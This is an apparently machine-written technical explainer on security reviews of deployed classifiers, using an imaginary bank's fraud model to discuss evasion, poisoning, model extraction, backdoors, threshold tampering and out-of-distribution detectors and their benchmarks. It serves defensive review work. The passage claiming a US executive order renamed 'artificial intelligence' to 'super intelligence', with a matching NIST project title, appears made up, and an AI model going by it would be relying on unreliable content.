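# Security review of deployed machine-learning models: unfamiliar inputs, access to predictions and tampering

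## A deployed model and what a security review asks of it

A predictive model is a program that takes a description of a case and returns a class, a score or a probability. Banks use such models to flag suspicious payments, factories to forecast when a machine will fail, and employers to sort job applications. A programmer writes the decision rule in ordinary software, but a predictive model's rule is derived from past cases by a training algorithm and exists only as a list of numbers, the weights. An engineer who reads an ordinary program can notice that someone has changed a limit of 1,000 to 100,000, but would learn almost nothing from reading a file of several million weights. A security review of a model therefore has to rely on indirect checks of the input data, the model's answers, and the files and memory used to run it.

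During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until the model's predictions fit the known outcomes of past cases well. The developers then measure accuracy on cases they had set aside, and someone approves the model. Once deployed, the model computes an answer for each new case, and its weights stay fixed. The approval is based on data the developers chose, but the inputs in deployment come from people they do not control, some of whom gain from a wrong answer.

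As an example, an imaginary bank uses a fraud classifier on card payments. For each payment, the model receives 30 numeric features, such as the amount, the hour, the age of the account and the minutes since the previous payment, and returns the probability that the payment is fraudulent. It handles one million requests a day, about twelve a second. Most come from the bank's own payment system and the rest from partner shops, which query the model before they ship expensive goods.

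### One request, step by step

Each request passes through the same seven stages, and an attacker has something to do at every one of them.

1. A caller sends the details of a payment. The cardholder never contacts the model, yet the cardholder picks the amount, the time and the shop, and so writes part of the input. A thief with a stolen card does the same, and can shape the payment until it looks harmless. An input that someone alters on purpose so that the model gets it wrong is an adversarial example.
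2. An access check compares the caller's credentials with a list and decides whether to answer. A stolen key gets an outsider past this check, and if the service sets no limit on requests, the outsider can collect answers all day.
3. Preprocessing code turns the raw details into the 30 numbers: it converts currencies, fills in missing values and rescales. A fault planted here, say a wrong exchange rate, distorts the answers while the weights file stays exactly as it was.
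4. The model applies its weights. In the simplest suitable model, logistic regression, this means computing $z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{30}x_{30}$, where the $x$ are the features and the 31 other numbers come from training. A neural network does the same kind of arithmetic with far more weights. Anyone who can write to the file or to the server's memory can change what the model computes, and a supplier may have planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) before the bank ever received the file.
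5. The model converts the raw score $z$, called a logit, into a probability: $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of −3.9 gives about 0.02. This probability is the confidence score. Each one that a caller sees gives away a little about the weights, and a caller who gathers enough of them can build a copy, which is model extraction.
6. The bank compares the probability with a decision threshold. Suppose it flags every payment at 0.02 or above and asks the cardholder to confirm. That sounds low, but if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, 0.02 is twenty times the average risk. The threshold is probably the easiest thing on the whole path to tamper with: it is one number in a configuration file, and raising it to 0.9 would switch off most of the protection.
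7. The service writes a log entry with the time, the caller, the input, the score and, in a well-run service, the version of the model. An intruder will want to delete entries. An operator who records only errors does the intruder's work, because a wrong prediction raises no error.

The list leaves out a feedback loop. Many operators retrain their models on the cases those models have processed, so an attacker can submit cases now to change the weights in a later round of training.

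The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary for these attacks, which for predictive models distinguishes evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion means disguising an input so that the model misclassifies it, as when a thief disguises a payment to get it past a fraud classifier. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model itself. Privacy attacks use the model's answers to extract information about the model or its training data. Most current guidance cites NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft successor with four co-authors, came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) announced the draft in a bulletin that emphasizes agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as return answers, so someone reviewing a fraud classifier loses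 little by staying with the 2025 edition for now.

A reviewer following this path has to establish three things: what inputs arrive and whether they resemble the training data; who receives predictions, how many, and in how much detail; and whether the model is still the one that was approved. For the last check, "the model" has to include the preprocessing code and the threshold, since changing either alters the decisions, as changing the weights does.

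### Where the questions come from

Most of this had been written down by the end of 2019. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) lists questions for security design reviews at Microsoft. Security engineers and data scientists rarely share skills, and the list was meant to let them talk without learning each other's trade.

Reviewers ask whether the team has defined a "well-formed input", how it enforces that definition, and what happens when an input doesn't meet it. For the bank, the definition might require exactly 30 finite numbers, an amount above zero and an hour between 0 and 23. These rules are easy to apply and catch broken or clumsy requests. But a one-day-old account that makes forty large payments at four in the morning can satisfy every rule, even though nothing like it occurred in training. Catching that requires a score for how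 unusual the whole combination is, and such scores are much less reliable than a range check.

Marshall and colleagues ask whether the model returns raw confidence scores that someone could record and duplicate. They recommend rounding the scores, because most legitimate callers don't need several decimal places. The bank could go further and send partner shops only "accept" or "confirm". They also ask which customers and partners the service authenticates, and whether the operator can revoke access promptly after a compromise. The reason for these questions is that many attacks on models begin with legitimate access. In that case the attacker is a paying customer whose valid key passes the access check.

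The harm from a copied model depends on what the model does. The owner of a film recommender may lose some revenue. Copying a fraud classifier is worse, because the thief can test thousands of disguised payments on the copy without any of them appearing in the bank's log. Marshall and colleagues describe this use of a stolen model and rate the theft as "important" when the model is used for security and "moderate" otherwise.

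They cover tampering in less depth. They ask how the team would know if someone had poisoned its data, whether it uses ready-made models from third parties, and whether it can roll back to an earlier version. They call data poisoning the greatest threat in machine learning at the time, because there was no standard way to detect it. But they never ask how an operator would know that the weights in service are the approved ones. They may have left this to ordinary software security, which they treat as the foundation for everything else. They judged that it was still easier to break the software beneath a model than to attack the learning itself.

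Another weakness of the list is that its questions have no pass marks. It recommends rounding and a minimum time between calls, but doesn't specify the number of places or seconds. A team can therefore answer every question and still not know whether its answers are good enough.

The newer source is an unfinished official document, an annotated outline that NIST (2026) circulated in January 2026. It covers security controls for organisations that use predictive models or fine-tune them (train an existing model further on their own data). A control is a numbered safeguard from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue for information systems. The outline is for an overlay, which is a selection from that catalogue with notes for one technology. To build the overlay, NIST starts from the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy, maps them to controls, marks the controls that a competent organisation should already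 have, and adapts the selection to two use cases.

One use case is predictive maintenance, in which a model reads sensor data, predicts failures and issues work orders. The other is candidate screening, in which a model scans CVs, predicts which applicants will succeed and does the first round of sorting. NIST considers both cases with the model running on the organisation's own machines and with a third party hosting it. The cases differ most in who can supply the input. An attacker who wants to mislead the maintenance model must first reach the sensors or their data, whereas anyone can send in a CV. The bank's case is closer to candidate screening, since anyone with a card number can make a payment.

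In both of NIST's cases, the organisation also updates the model using results, such as which repairs proved necessary or which people it hired. "Unchanged" therefore has to mean that the file has had no unapproved changes, and a reviewer needs the record of approvals as well as the file.

The outline describes eleven controls in detail and lists nearly fifty more by name. One of the eleven is least privilege, the rule that everyone gets only the access their task requires. NIST applies it to software as well as to people, and suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that answers requests and the monitoring tools. At the bank, for example, the answering service would be allowed to read the weights file but not write to it. An intruder who took over that service could then collect scores but not replace the model on disk.

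Several of the other ten entries address the same questions. The entry on baseline configuration extends the inventory of approved settings to machine-learning libraries, model architectures and data pipelines. Under impact analysis, NIST warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour, which is a more general form of the threshold problem from step 6. For real-time monitoring, NIST wants automated tools that detect attempts to poison or evade the model, and patterns of responses that may mean someone is extracting information about it. It doesn't explain how a tool would distinguish such a pattern from a customer's heavy use.

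Of the many controls listed in NIST's outline, input validation, output filtering, and software and information integrity would matter most here, and they match the three questions almost one for one. The outline gives only their names and numbers. NIST has not yet tied them to particular attacks or explained how to apply them to a model, so a reviewer cannot cite the outline as guidance on, for example, checking the integrity of weights.

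The finished text is late. NIST first aimed to have a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. It moved the target in its January outline to the third quarter (April to June 2026) for both NISTIR 8605A, the volume on predictive models, and a general volume on method. In early December 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed the January outline as its newest document and had no draft of either volume. NIST's *News & Updates* lists drafts on mobile networks, storage and AI data centres between late June and late October, but no overlay.

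NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September had directed US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Older documents keep their old names, so it helps to search for the draft under both names. The overlays will be voluntary. They assume that the organisation already runs NIST's baseline of controls for moderate-impact systems, which a small firm with one purchased model may well not do.

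Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job candidates, to make them accurate, robust and resistant to attack. The duties for high-risk systems were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

### Counting hits and false alarms

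None of these documents specifies how good a check must be, so the reviewer needs a way to measure how well one works. The fraud classifier provides an example, here with invented figures. Suppose that 1,000 of a day's million payments are fraudulent. Cardholders dispute those payments over the following weeks, and the bank can then measure how well the model did at two possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged (of 1,000) | Honest payments flagged (of 999,000) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
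|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 9,990 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 900 | 49,950 | 90% | 5% |

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the model flags, here 800 out of 1,000. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000. Lowering the threshold raises both. At a threshold of 0.001, the bank catches another 100 frauds a day but also bothers about 40,000 more honest customers.

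When real cases are rare, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent can still mean that most alarms are false. At the threshold of 0.02, the bank flags 10,790 payments, of which 800 are frauds, or about 7 in every 100. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than real detections. The same arithmetic applies to any detector that watches the model. A detector for unfamiliar inputs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate will raise roughly 10,000 alarms on a day without attacks, and these will go unread unless someone has time to review them.

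Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often compare detectors by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not. It is the chance that the detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, with a tie counting as half. If three frauds score 0.40, 0.05 and 0.003, and four honest payments score 0.010, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.0005, the fraud scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a fraud and an honest payment. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

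The "area" in AUROC's name is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The table gives only two thresholds. Joining their points to each other and to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94.

An AUROC of 0.94 is respectable, but about 96 percent of the area under the curve lies at false-alarm rates above 5 percent, where the bank would flag more than 50,000 payments a day and would never choose to operate. Two detectors can share this AUROC even if, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, one catches 80 percent of frauds and the other catches 30 percent. A reviewer who sees only an AUROC should ask for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that the organisation can handle.

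All these figures also describe a fixed set of past cases. A thief who finds out which payments are among the 200 missed frauds will make more like them, and next month's detection rate will drop even though nobody has changed the model.

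## How software scores whether an input resembles the training data

The check that takes the least computation compares each request with a schema, a written description of the requests that a service accepts. A short program can do this before the model runs, without access to the model. At twelve requests a second, the check uses almost no computing time. When the program rejects a request, it can report which rule the request broke, whereas the statistical scores discussed below rarely come with so clear a reason.

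### Schemas

A schema for the bank's fraud classifier would contain rules on types, ranges and combinations. A type rule might require the amount to be a number and the currency code to appear on a list. A range rule sets minimum and maximum values for a field. A combination rule compares fields. For example, the minutes since the previous payment cannot exceed the age of the account. These rules catch errors such as a partner shop swapping two columns after a software update, or someone storing a missing value as −999. Such errors are probably more common than attacks, and the model returns an ordinary-looking probability for each one.

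Some ranges follow from the meaning of a field. For the others, the team can use the smallest and largest values in the training data, which causes few false alarms. Suppose the bank trained on one million payments and customers' habits haven't changed. A new payment then has about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the highest training value of a given feature, and the same chance of falling below the lowest. With 30 features there are 60 limits, so a day's million payments should produce at most about 60 alerts, which one person could read in a morning.

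The rules raise few alerts because their limits are very loose. Together the limits form a box with one dimension per feature. If the training data form a round cloud that just touches every side of the box, the cloud fills 79 percent of the box when there are two features. With 30 features it fills about two parts in a hundred trillion, and a payment anywhere in the empty remainder passes every range rule. Combination rules exclude some of that space, but 30 features make 435 pairs, and few teams will write a rule for each. The rules can miss even a simple error, such as a shop starting to send amounts in pence instead of pounds. A £12 lunch then arrives as 1,200, which is within the limits because £1,200 is a normal price for a television.

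### Scores computed from the model's answer

To catch odd combinations, software needs a single number for how unusual the whole input is. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a detector that flags an input $x$ as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its score $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$, that is, when $S(x) \ge \lambda$. Other papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means a familiar input, and anyone who reads a detector's code should check which convention it uses. The four families below are all "post-hoc", which means an engineer can attach them to a trained model without retraining it.

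The oldest of them is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is simply the model's confidence score. A classifier with several classes computes a logit $z_c$ for each class $c$ and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c\, p_c$$

One method takes the highest probability the model assigns to any class and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Models are often less confident about inputs unlike their training data, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and a network can assign a class a probability of 0.99 when the input is nonsensical.

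Energy scores use the same logits but skip the division:

$$\mathrm{LSE}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

LSE stands for log-sum-exp. The energy itself is the negative of this quantity, so a high LSE counts as familiar.

Suppose the bank had a model with three classes: honest payment, stolen card and hijacked account. One payment has logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 58.32. The top probability is 54.60/58.32, or about 0.94, and the LSE is log 58.32, or about 4.07. A second payment has logits (2, −1, −2), with exponentials 7.39, 0.37 and 0.14 and a sum of 7.89. Its top probability is again about 0.94, but its LSE is only 2.07. Each of its logits is 2 lower than the first payment's, which lowers the LSE by 2 but cancels out in the softmax fraction.

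De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call the two kinds of information "level" and "sharpness". Level is how strongly an input matches its best class in absolute terms, and sharpness is how far that class stands out from the others. They prove that adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax score unchanged, so this score contains no information about level. For LSE they derive an approximation that holds when the logits are close together:

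$$\mathrm{LSE} \approx \log K + \bar z + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar z$ is the average logit. For the first payment, this gives 1.10 + 1.67 + 1.44 = 4.21, near the exact value of 4.07. The average logit is one of the terms added, which is why LSE dropped by 2 in the example.

Whether a lower level indicates an unfamiliar input depends on the network. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares detectors on several image classifiers, each with five sets of unfamiliar images. On MobileNetV3-L, a small network designed for phones, energy had an average AUROC of 0.83 and MSP 0.80. On ConvNeXt-B, a larger and newer network, MSP again averaged 0.80, but energy fell to 0.57 and did slightly worse than guessing on one of the five sets. An operator who upgraded from MobileNetV3-L to ConvNeXt-B and kept the energy detector would have lost most of the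 detector's value, probably without noticing.

Neither score helps with the simple version of the fraud classifier. Logistic regression has one logit, and the fraud probability, the MSP and the LSE are all computed from it, so the two scores add no information to the fraud probability. MSP would flag payments with a fraud probability near 0.5, which the bank already stops because they are far above its threshold of 0.02. A reviewer told that a two-class model has "confidence-based OOD detection" should ask what it adds to the model's predicted probability.

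### Scores computed from distances

The other two families measure how far an input lies from the training data. They usually compare internal features, the numbers in the last layer of a neural network before the logits, because the network has learned to give similar cases similar features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of these numbers for input $x$.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out the Mahalanobis method, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. Setting it up takes one pass through the labelled training data:

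1. Run every training example through the network and record $\phi(x_i)$.
2. For each class $c$, average the vectors of its $N_c$ examples to get the class mean $\hat\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute from the differences one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

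In service, the detector computes the squared distance from a new input to each class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\, \hat\Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c), \qquad S(x) = \min_c d_c(x)$$

The inverse matrix lets this method catch combinations that a range rule misses. For example, two features could be the amount of a payment and the cardholder's usual spending, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A large payment by a heavy spender could be at (2, 2), and a large payment by someone who normally spends little could be at (2, −2). Both points are the same straight-line distance from the centre and within the normal range on each feature, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second.

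The formula assumes that each class forms an oval cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Fraud may not fit this assumption, since stolen cards and hijacked accounts could form separate clusters whose average resembles neither. Real networks violate it too. The method worked well on small image sets but was unstable on large ones until Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to length 1 before computing distances, a variant called Mahalanobis++. Kim and Yoon add a term for how much an input's distances to the class means vary. They observed that a normal input tends to be close to one class mean and far from the others, while an unfamiliar input is moderately far from all of them.

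Nearest-neighbour detection makes no assumption about shape. The detector stores the feature vectors of the training examples, measures the distance from the new input to each of them, and takes the $k$-th smallest:

$$S(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training example. With $k=1$, a single mislabelled or planted training record would make every input near it look familiar. A larger $k$ requires an input to have several training examples nearby to look familiar.

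The nearest-neighbour detector needs far more storage than the Mahalanobis detector. If the bank's network had 64 internal features, the Mahalanobis detector would store two class means and one matrix, about 4,200 numbers. For a million training payments, the nearest-neighbour detector would store 64 million numbers, or about 256 megabytes. A server can handle that, but the operator must then protect a second file derived from customers' payments and rebuild it after every retraining.

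In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that is close to a schema. They split each class's training examples into clusters and record the minimum and maximum of every internal feature in each cluster. A new input's score is the number of its features that fall outside the limits of the best-fitting cluster. Each cluster's limits form a box, and many small boxes enclose much less empty space than one large box. An engineer can also see which limits an input broke, although an internal feature means less to a human than a named input such as "hour".

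What a reviewer can add to a finished model depends on what the detector has to read.

| Check | What it reads | What it stores | Can a reviewer add it to a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Raw input | The rules | Yes, without touching the model |
| MSP | Class probabilities | A threshold | Yes, even if a vendor hosts the model, provided it returns probabilities |
| Energy | Logits | A threshold | Only if the operator can read the logits |
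| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | Class means and one covariance matrix | Only with access to the network's layers and, once, to labelled training data |
| $k$-th nearest example | Internal features | A feature vector for every stored example | Only with access to the network's layers and lasting storage of features from training data |

The energy can't be calculated from the probabilities, because softmax removes the overall level of the model's raw outputs. Marshall and colleagues recommend rounding the scores to make the model harder to copy, but rounding also removes detail that MSP needs, so the detector should run before the rounding. If a hosted model returns only a class, the bank could still compute distances on the 30 raw inputs, but it would need the vendor's training data. If it used its own past requests instead, it would learn whether a payment is unusual for the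 bank, but not whether the model trained on anything like it.

### From a score to an alert

A score of 80 means nothing until someone decides which scores are high. The usual method needs only normal data. *MM++* (2026), which proposes another distance-based detector, gives the rule for a score on which high values mean familiar:

$$P\big(S(x) \ge \tau \mid x \text{ is normal}\big) = 0.95$$

The bank would set aside 100,000 recent payments that it had not used for training, score them and put the threshold $\tau$ at the 5,000th lowest score. About 5 percent of normal payments would then score below it. The payments set aside must be new to the detector as well as to the model. A stored training example is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so a threshold based on training examples would flag far more than 5 percent of new payments.

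The 95 percent figure is a convention from research papers and a poor choice for most services. If 1,000 of the bank's million daily requests are OOD and the detector catches 80 percent of them, it raises 800 true alerts. It also flags 5 percent of the 999,000 normal requests, which adds 49,950 false alerts. About one in 63 of the 50,750 alerts is real. At two minutes per alert, the bank would need more than 200 people working full time to read them.

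The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of requests that are OOD, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, is

$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half the alerts to be real, the bank would need a false-positive rate of $f = 800/999{,}000$, or 0.08 percent, while still catching 80 percent of the OOD requests. That requires a much stricter threshold, and a detector can keep its detection rate there only if the scores of OOD and in-distribution requests hardly overlap.

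It makes more sense to base the threshold on how many false alerts the staff can read. If the fraud team can read 200 a day, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.02 percent, which puts the threshold at the 20th lowest of the 100,000 held-out scores. Because that estimate rests on only 20 cases, the true rate could easily be a fifth higher or lower by chance. With only 1,000 held-out payments, the bank couldn't set this threshold, since it would expect 0.2 of them to fall below it.

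Instead of having staff review each alert, the bank could ask the cardholder to confirm every flagged payment. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, though, that would annoy nearly 50,000 honest customers a day. The bank could also log the alerts and look only at their daily total, which would test the day's payments as a batch.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare these detectors mostly on photographs, and OpenOOD is the most widely used set of tests. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), separates near-OOD images, which show new kinds of object in a familiar style, from far-OOD images, which also differ obviously in style. Handwritten digits sent to a classifier of colour photographs, for example, are far-OOD.

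For the largest test in version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues use classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Another 45,000 ImageNet photographs serve as normal inputs. The near-OOD group has 49,000 images from 980 other categories, plus NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images. The far-OOD group contains pictures of plants, pictures of textures and a general collection of web photographs. Earlier researchers had often tuned their detectors on the test images, so Zhang and colleagues set aside other images for tuning.

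The table gives AUROC values on this test for two networks, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 figures for the first four detectors come from Zhang and colleagues. The rest come from Yahiaoui and colleagues, who reported no energy result for ViT-B/16.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
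| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| $k$-th nearest example | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Bounding boxes, averaged over classes | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Every detector does worse on near-OOD images. For ImageNet, part of the gap exists because Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the two groups by how difficult they were for detectors. But the gap also appears where they grouped datasets by content. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a recent detector with CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, as normal data. The detector's AUROC is 0.9997 on handwritten digits and 0.84 on CIFAR-10, a related collection with ten other classes. A reviewer should therefore be wary of a vendor's figure if the unfamiliar data were easy to distinguish from the normal data.

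The Mahalanobis row is the strangest because the original method performs close to chance on near-OOD images with ResNet-50 but beats both MSP and the nearest-neighbour method with ViT-B/16. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and concluded that none was best in every case, and Yahiaoui and colleagues wrote the same three years later.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.76 can still flag most normal images at a fixed threshold. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50, MSP has to flag 66 percent of normal images to catch 95 percent of the near-OOD ones, and the best method in their comparison still flags 60 percent. Papers call this figure FPR@95, but the name has two meanings. Under the OpenOOD convention, it is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95 percent of the OOD inputs. Elsewhere, it is the share of OOD inputs missed when the detector accepts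 95 percent of the normal ones. FPR@95 values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses the second definition and introduces a harder test. Most benchmarks take their OOD images from a different source than their normal images, so a detector can score well by detecting differences in how the two sets were collected. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* instead takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had re-labelled the set's 50,000 images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these, with a third joining when they disagreed, and confirmed that 655 show things that belong to no ImageNet class. One was a tropical fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 images did show an ImageNet class.

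The best of 21 detectors, paired with the best of eight ImageNet-trained classifiers, missed 64 percent of these 655 images when it flagged 5 percent of normal images. With ResNet-50, the best detector missed 80 percent. When models that match images with text were included, every combination still missed at least 51 percent. A bank whose detector missed 64 percent would catch about 360 of its 1,000 daily OOD requests, rather than the 80 percent assumed in the calculation above, and would have the same 49,950 false alarms.

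Harmless changes also cause trouble. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the normal images included blurred photographs, drawings and other altered versions of the 1,000 classes. A good detector should accept these, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but all the methods they tried had serious difficulty. The bank would face a similar problem in the week before Christmas, when honest customers make many payments unlike those of the rest of the year.

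### Why a benchmark winner may lose elsewhere

Most teams will choose a detector because it ranked high in a published table. De la Jara and colleagues tested whether such rankings carry over to a new deployment. They used models that classify images by comparing them with the names of the classes, which lets an operator define new classes without training. With one such model, CLIP, they ran seven detectors on 17 image collections, including bird species, satellite pictures and line drawings. They kept the code, image preparation and evaluation rules the same throughout.

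The next table shows how many out-of-distribution (OOD) images four of the detectors caught while wrongly flagging 5 percent of normal images. MaxLogit uses the largest logit, so it measures the level of the logits. MCM uses a softmax score, which measures sharpness, or how much the top class stands out from the others. NegLabel adds a long list of dictionary words outside the classes and checks whether the image matches them better than it matches the class names.

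| Normal images | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 25% | 39% | 4% | 53% |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 98% | 77% | 98% | 98% |
| Satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 39% | 2% | 100% | 62% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 35% | 17% | 61% | 11% |

The Mahalanobis detector was close to perfect on satellite pictures but useless on ImageNet-1K, given that flagging images at random would catch 5 percent. It had the best average of the seven detectors over 16 of the collections. De la Jara and colleagues left one out because its OOD images overlapped with the collection. All seven detectors caught less than 20 percent on at least one collection.

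In a second experiment, De la Jara and colleagues compared five detectors on three models in 13 settings. Changing only the model changed which detector performed best in 7 of the 13 settings. In 33 of the 39 pairs of model and setting, the same detector ranked first in more than 95 percent of resamplings of the images, so most of these results were not near-ties.

They explain the reversals by level and sharpness. An ordinary photograph usually matches one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names much better than the rest, so sharpness is informative there. Even normal satellite pictures match none of their class names clearly, so a sharpness score is uninformative for them. MaxLogit also fell further behind MCM as De la Jara and colleagues added ImageNet classes, so a team that extends its list of classes may need another detector.

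The study has limits for a reviewer of ordinary classifiers. All its models match images with text, and their logits differ so little from one another that energy is effectively an average. Energy's poor result on these models (3 percent caught on ImageNet-1K) is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a conventional network. Most of the 13 settings also share one pool of OOD images, some of which may belong to a class that the model knows. Two of the seven changes occurred in settings without this problem.

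But conventional classifiers show the same instability. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that which detectors perform best depends on the network, how it was trained and how far the OOD images are from the normal ones. They cite a comparison of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes, in which no detector was best for every recipe. So retraining a network with a new recipe can change which detector works best, even if the design stays the same.

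Some evidence supports two remedies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured eight geometric properties of a trained network's internal features, such as how tightly each class clusters, and used them to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors without any out-of-distribution data. They fitted the predictor on one type of network and tested it on another. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55 to 80 percent. This slightly overstates the benefit, because they judged each shortlist by its best member, which an operator wouldn't be able to identify.

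De la Jara and colleagues instead combine the detector's score, the level and the sharpness. They convert each to a percentile among normal images and use the lowest of the three, so one abnormal signal is enough for an alert. With CLIP and the MCM detector, this raised the average share of OOD images caught across five tasks from 57 to 70 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The averages also improved on two other models, but results got worse on five of the ten individual tasks. The combination is a reasonable default for a team without OOD examples, but it needs testing like any other detector.

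### Tests on the system's own data

These results all come from image classifiers, and a bank has little reason to expect the same numbers, or even the same ranking of methods, on payment records. A reviewer should ask for a test on the deployed model's own inputs. For this test, the team first works out the allowable false-alarm rate from the number of alerts staff can read in a day. It then sets the threshold using recent normal payments that neither the model nor the detector has used.

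Finding unfamiliar inputs with known origins is harder. The team can use payments from a product that the bank launched after training, or requests from a partner shop that joined later. It can also leave one country out of the training data, train a trial copy of the model and see how many of that country's payments the detector flags. It should add some deliberate faults, such as amounts in pence, and report each group separately, because an average over easy and hard groups hides the failures. The groups also need to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If the detector flags 40 percent of 200 cases, the true rate could be from about 33 to 47 percent.

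The reviewer should see, for each group, how many cases the schema caught alone and how many more the statistical score caught. If the score adds almost nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.02 percent, the bank may do better to write more combination rules. Even a good result applies only to inputs that nobody designed to pass the detector. It also measures only the detection of unusual inputs, many of which the model may classify correctly. The team should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model, adds a class or changes the preprocessing code.

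## Why unfamiliar inputs get through

Some OOD inputs pass a detector because the classifier never learned the features that would distinguish them from familiar inputs. Others pass because an attacker designed them to. The two problems need different remedies, and a detector that works well on inputs of the first kind may fail completely against an attacker.

### Features the classifier never learned

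MSP, energy and both distance methods reuse a network that engineers trained for a different task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no change of formula can fix this.

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. A network that sorts cars from trucks gains nothing from learning how a dog differs from both.
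2. The network may therefore compute the same internal features for an OOD input as for a normal one. No distance between features can then separate the two. The logits can't either, because the network computes them from those features.
3. Even where some features do differ, they are usually a small share of the total. A distance formula needs weights for all of them, and the best weights depend on OOD inputs that nobody has seen yet.
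4. A confidence score measures doubt about which known label fits best. A normal input can fit two labels equally well, and an OOD input can fit one label very well.

Checking an input for unusual features or an uncertain label doesn't show whether it came from a different distribution.

Suppose the bank trained its classifier on stolen-card fraud, and criminals then start phoning cardholders to talk them into buying gift cards. The classifier may rely on signs of theft such as a new device or an odd location. The victim pays from home on their usual phone, so the classifier outputs a low fraud probability and its internal features resemble those of an honest payment. One of the 30 inputs might have revealed the scam, but nothing in the training data would have led the network to give it much weight.

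In a small example of this, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95 percent accurate, then gave it photographs of dogs. The network's features for the dogs overlapped almost completely with those for the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

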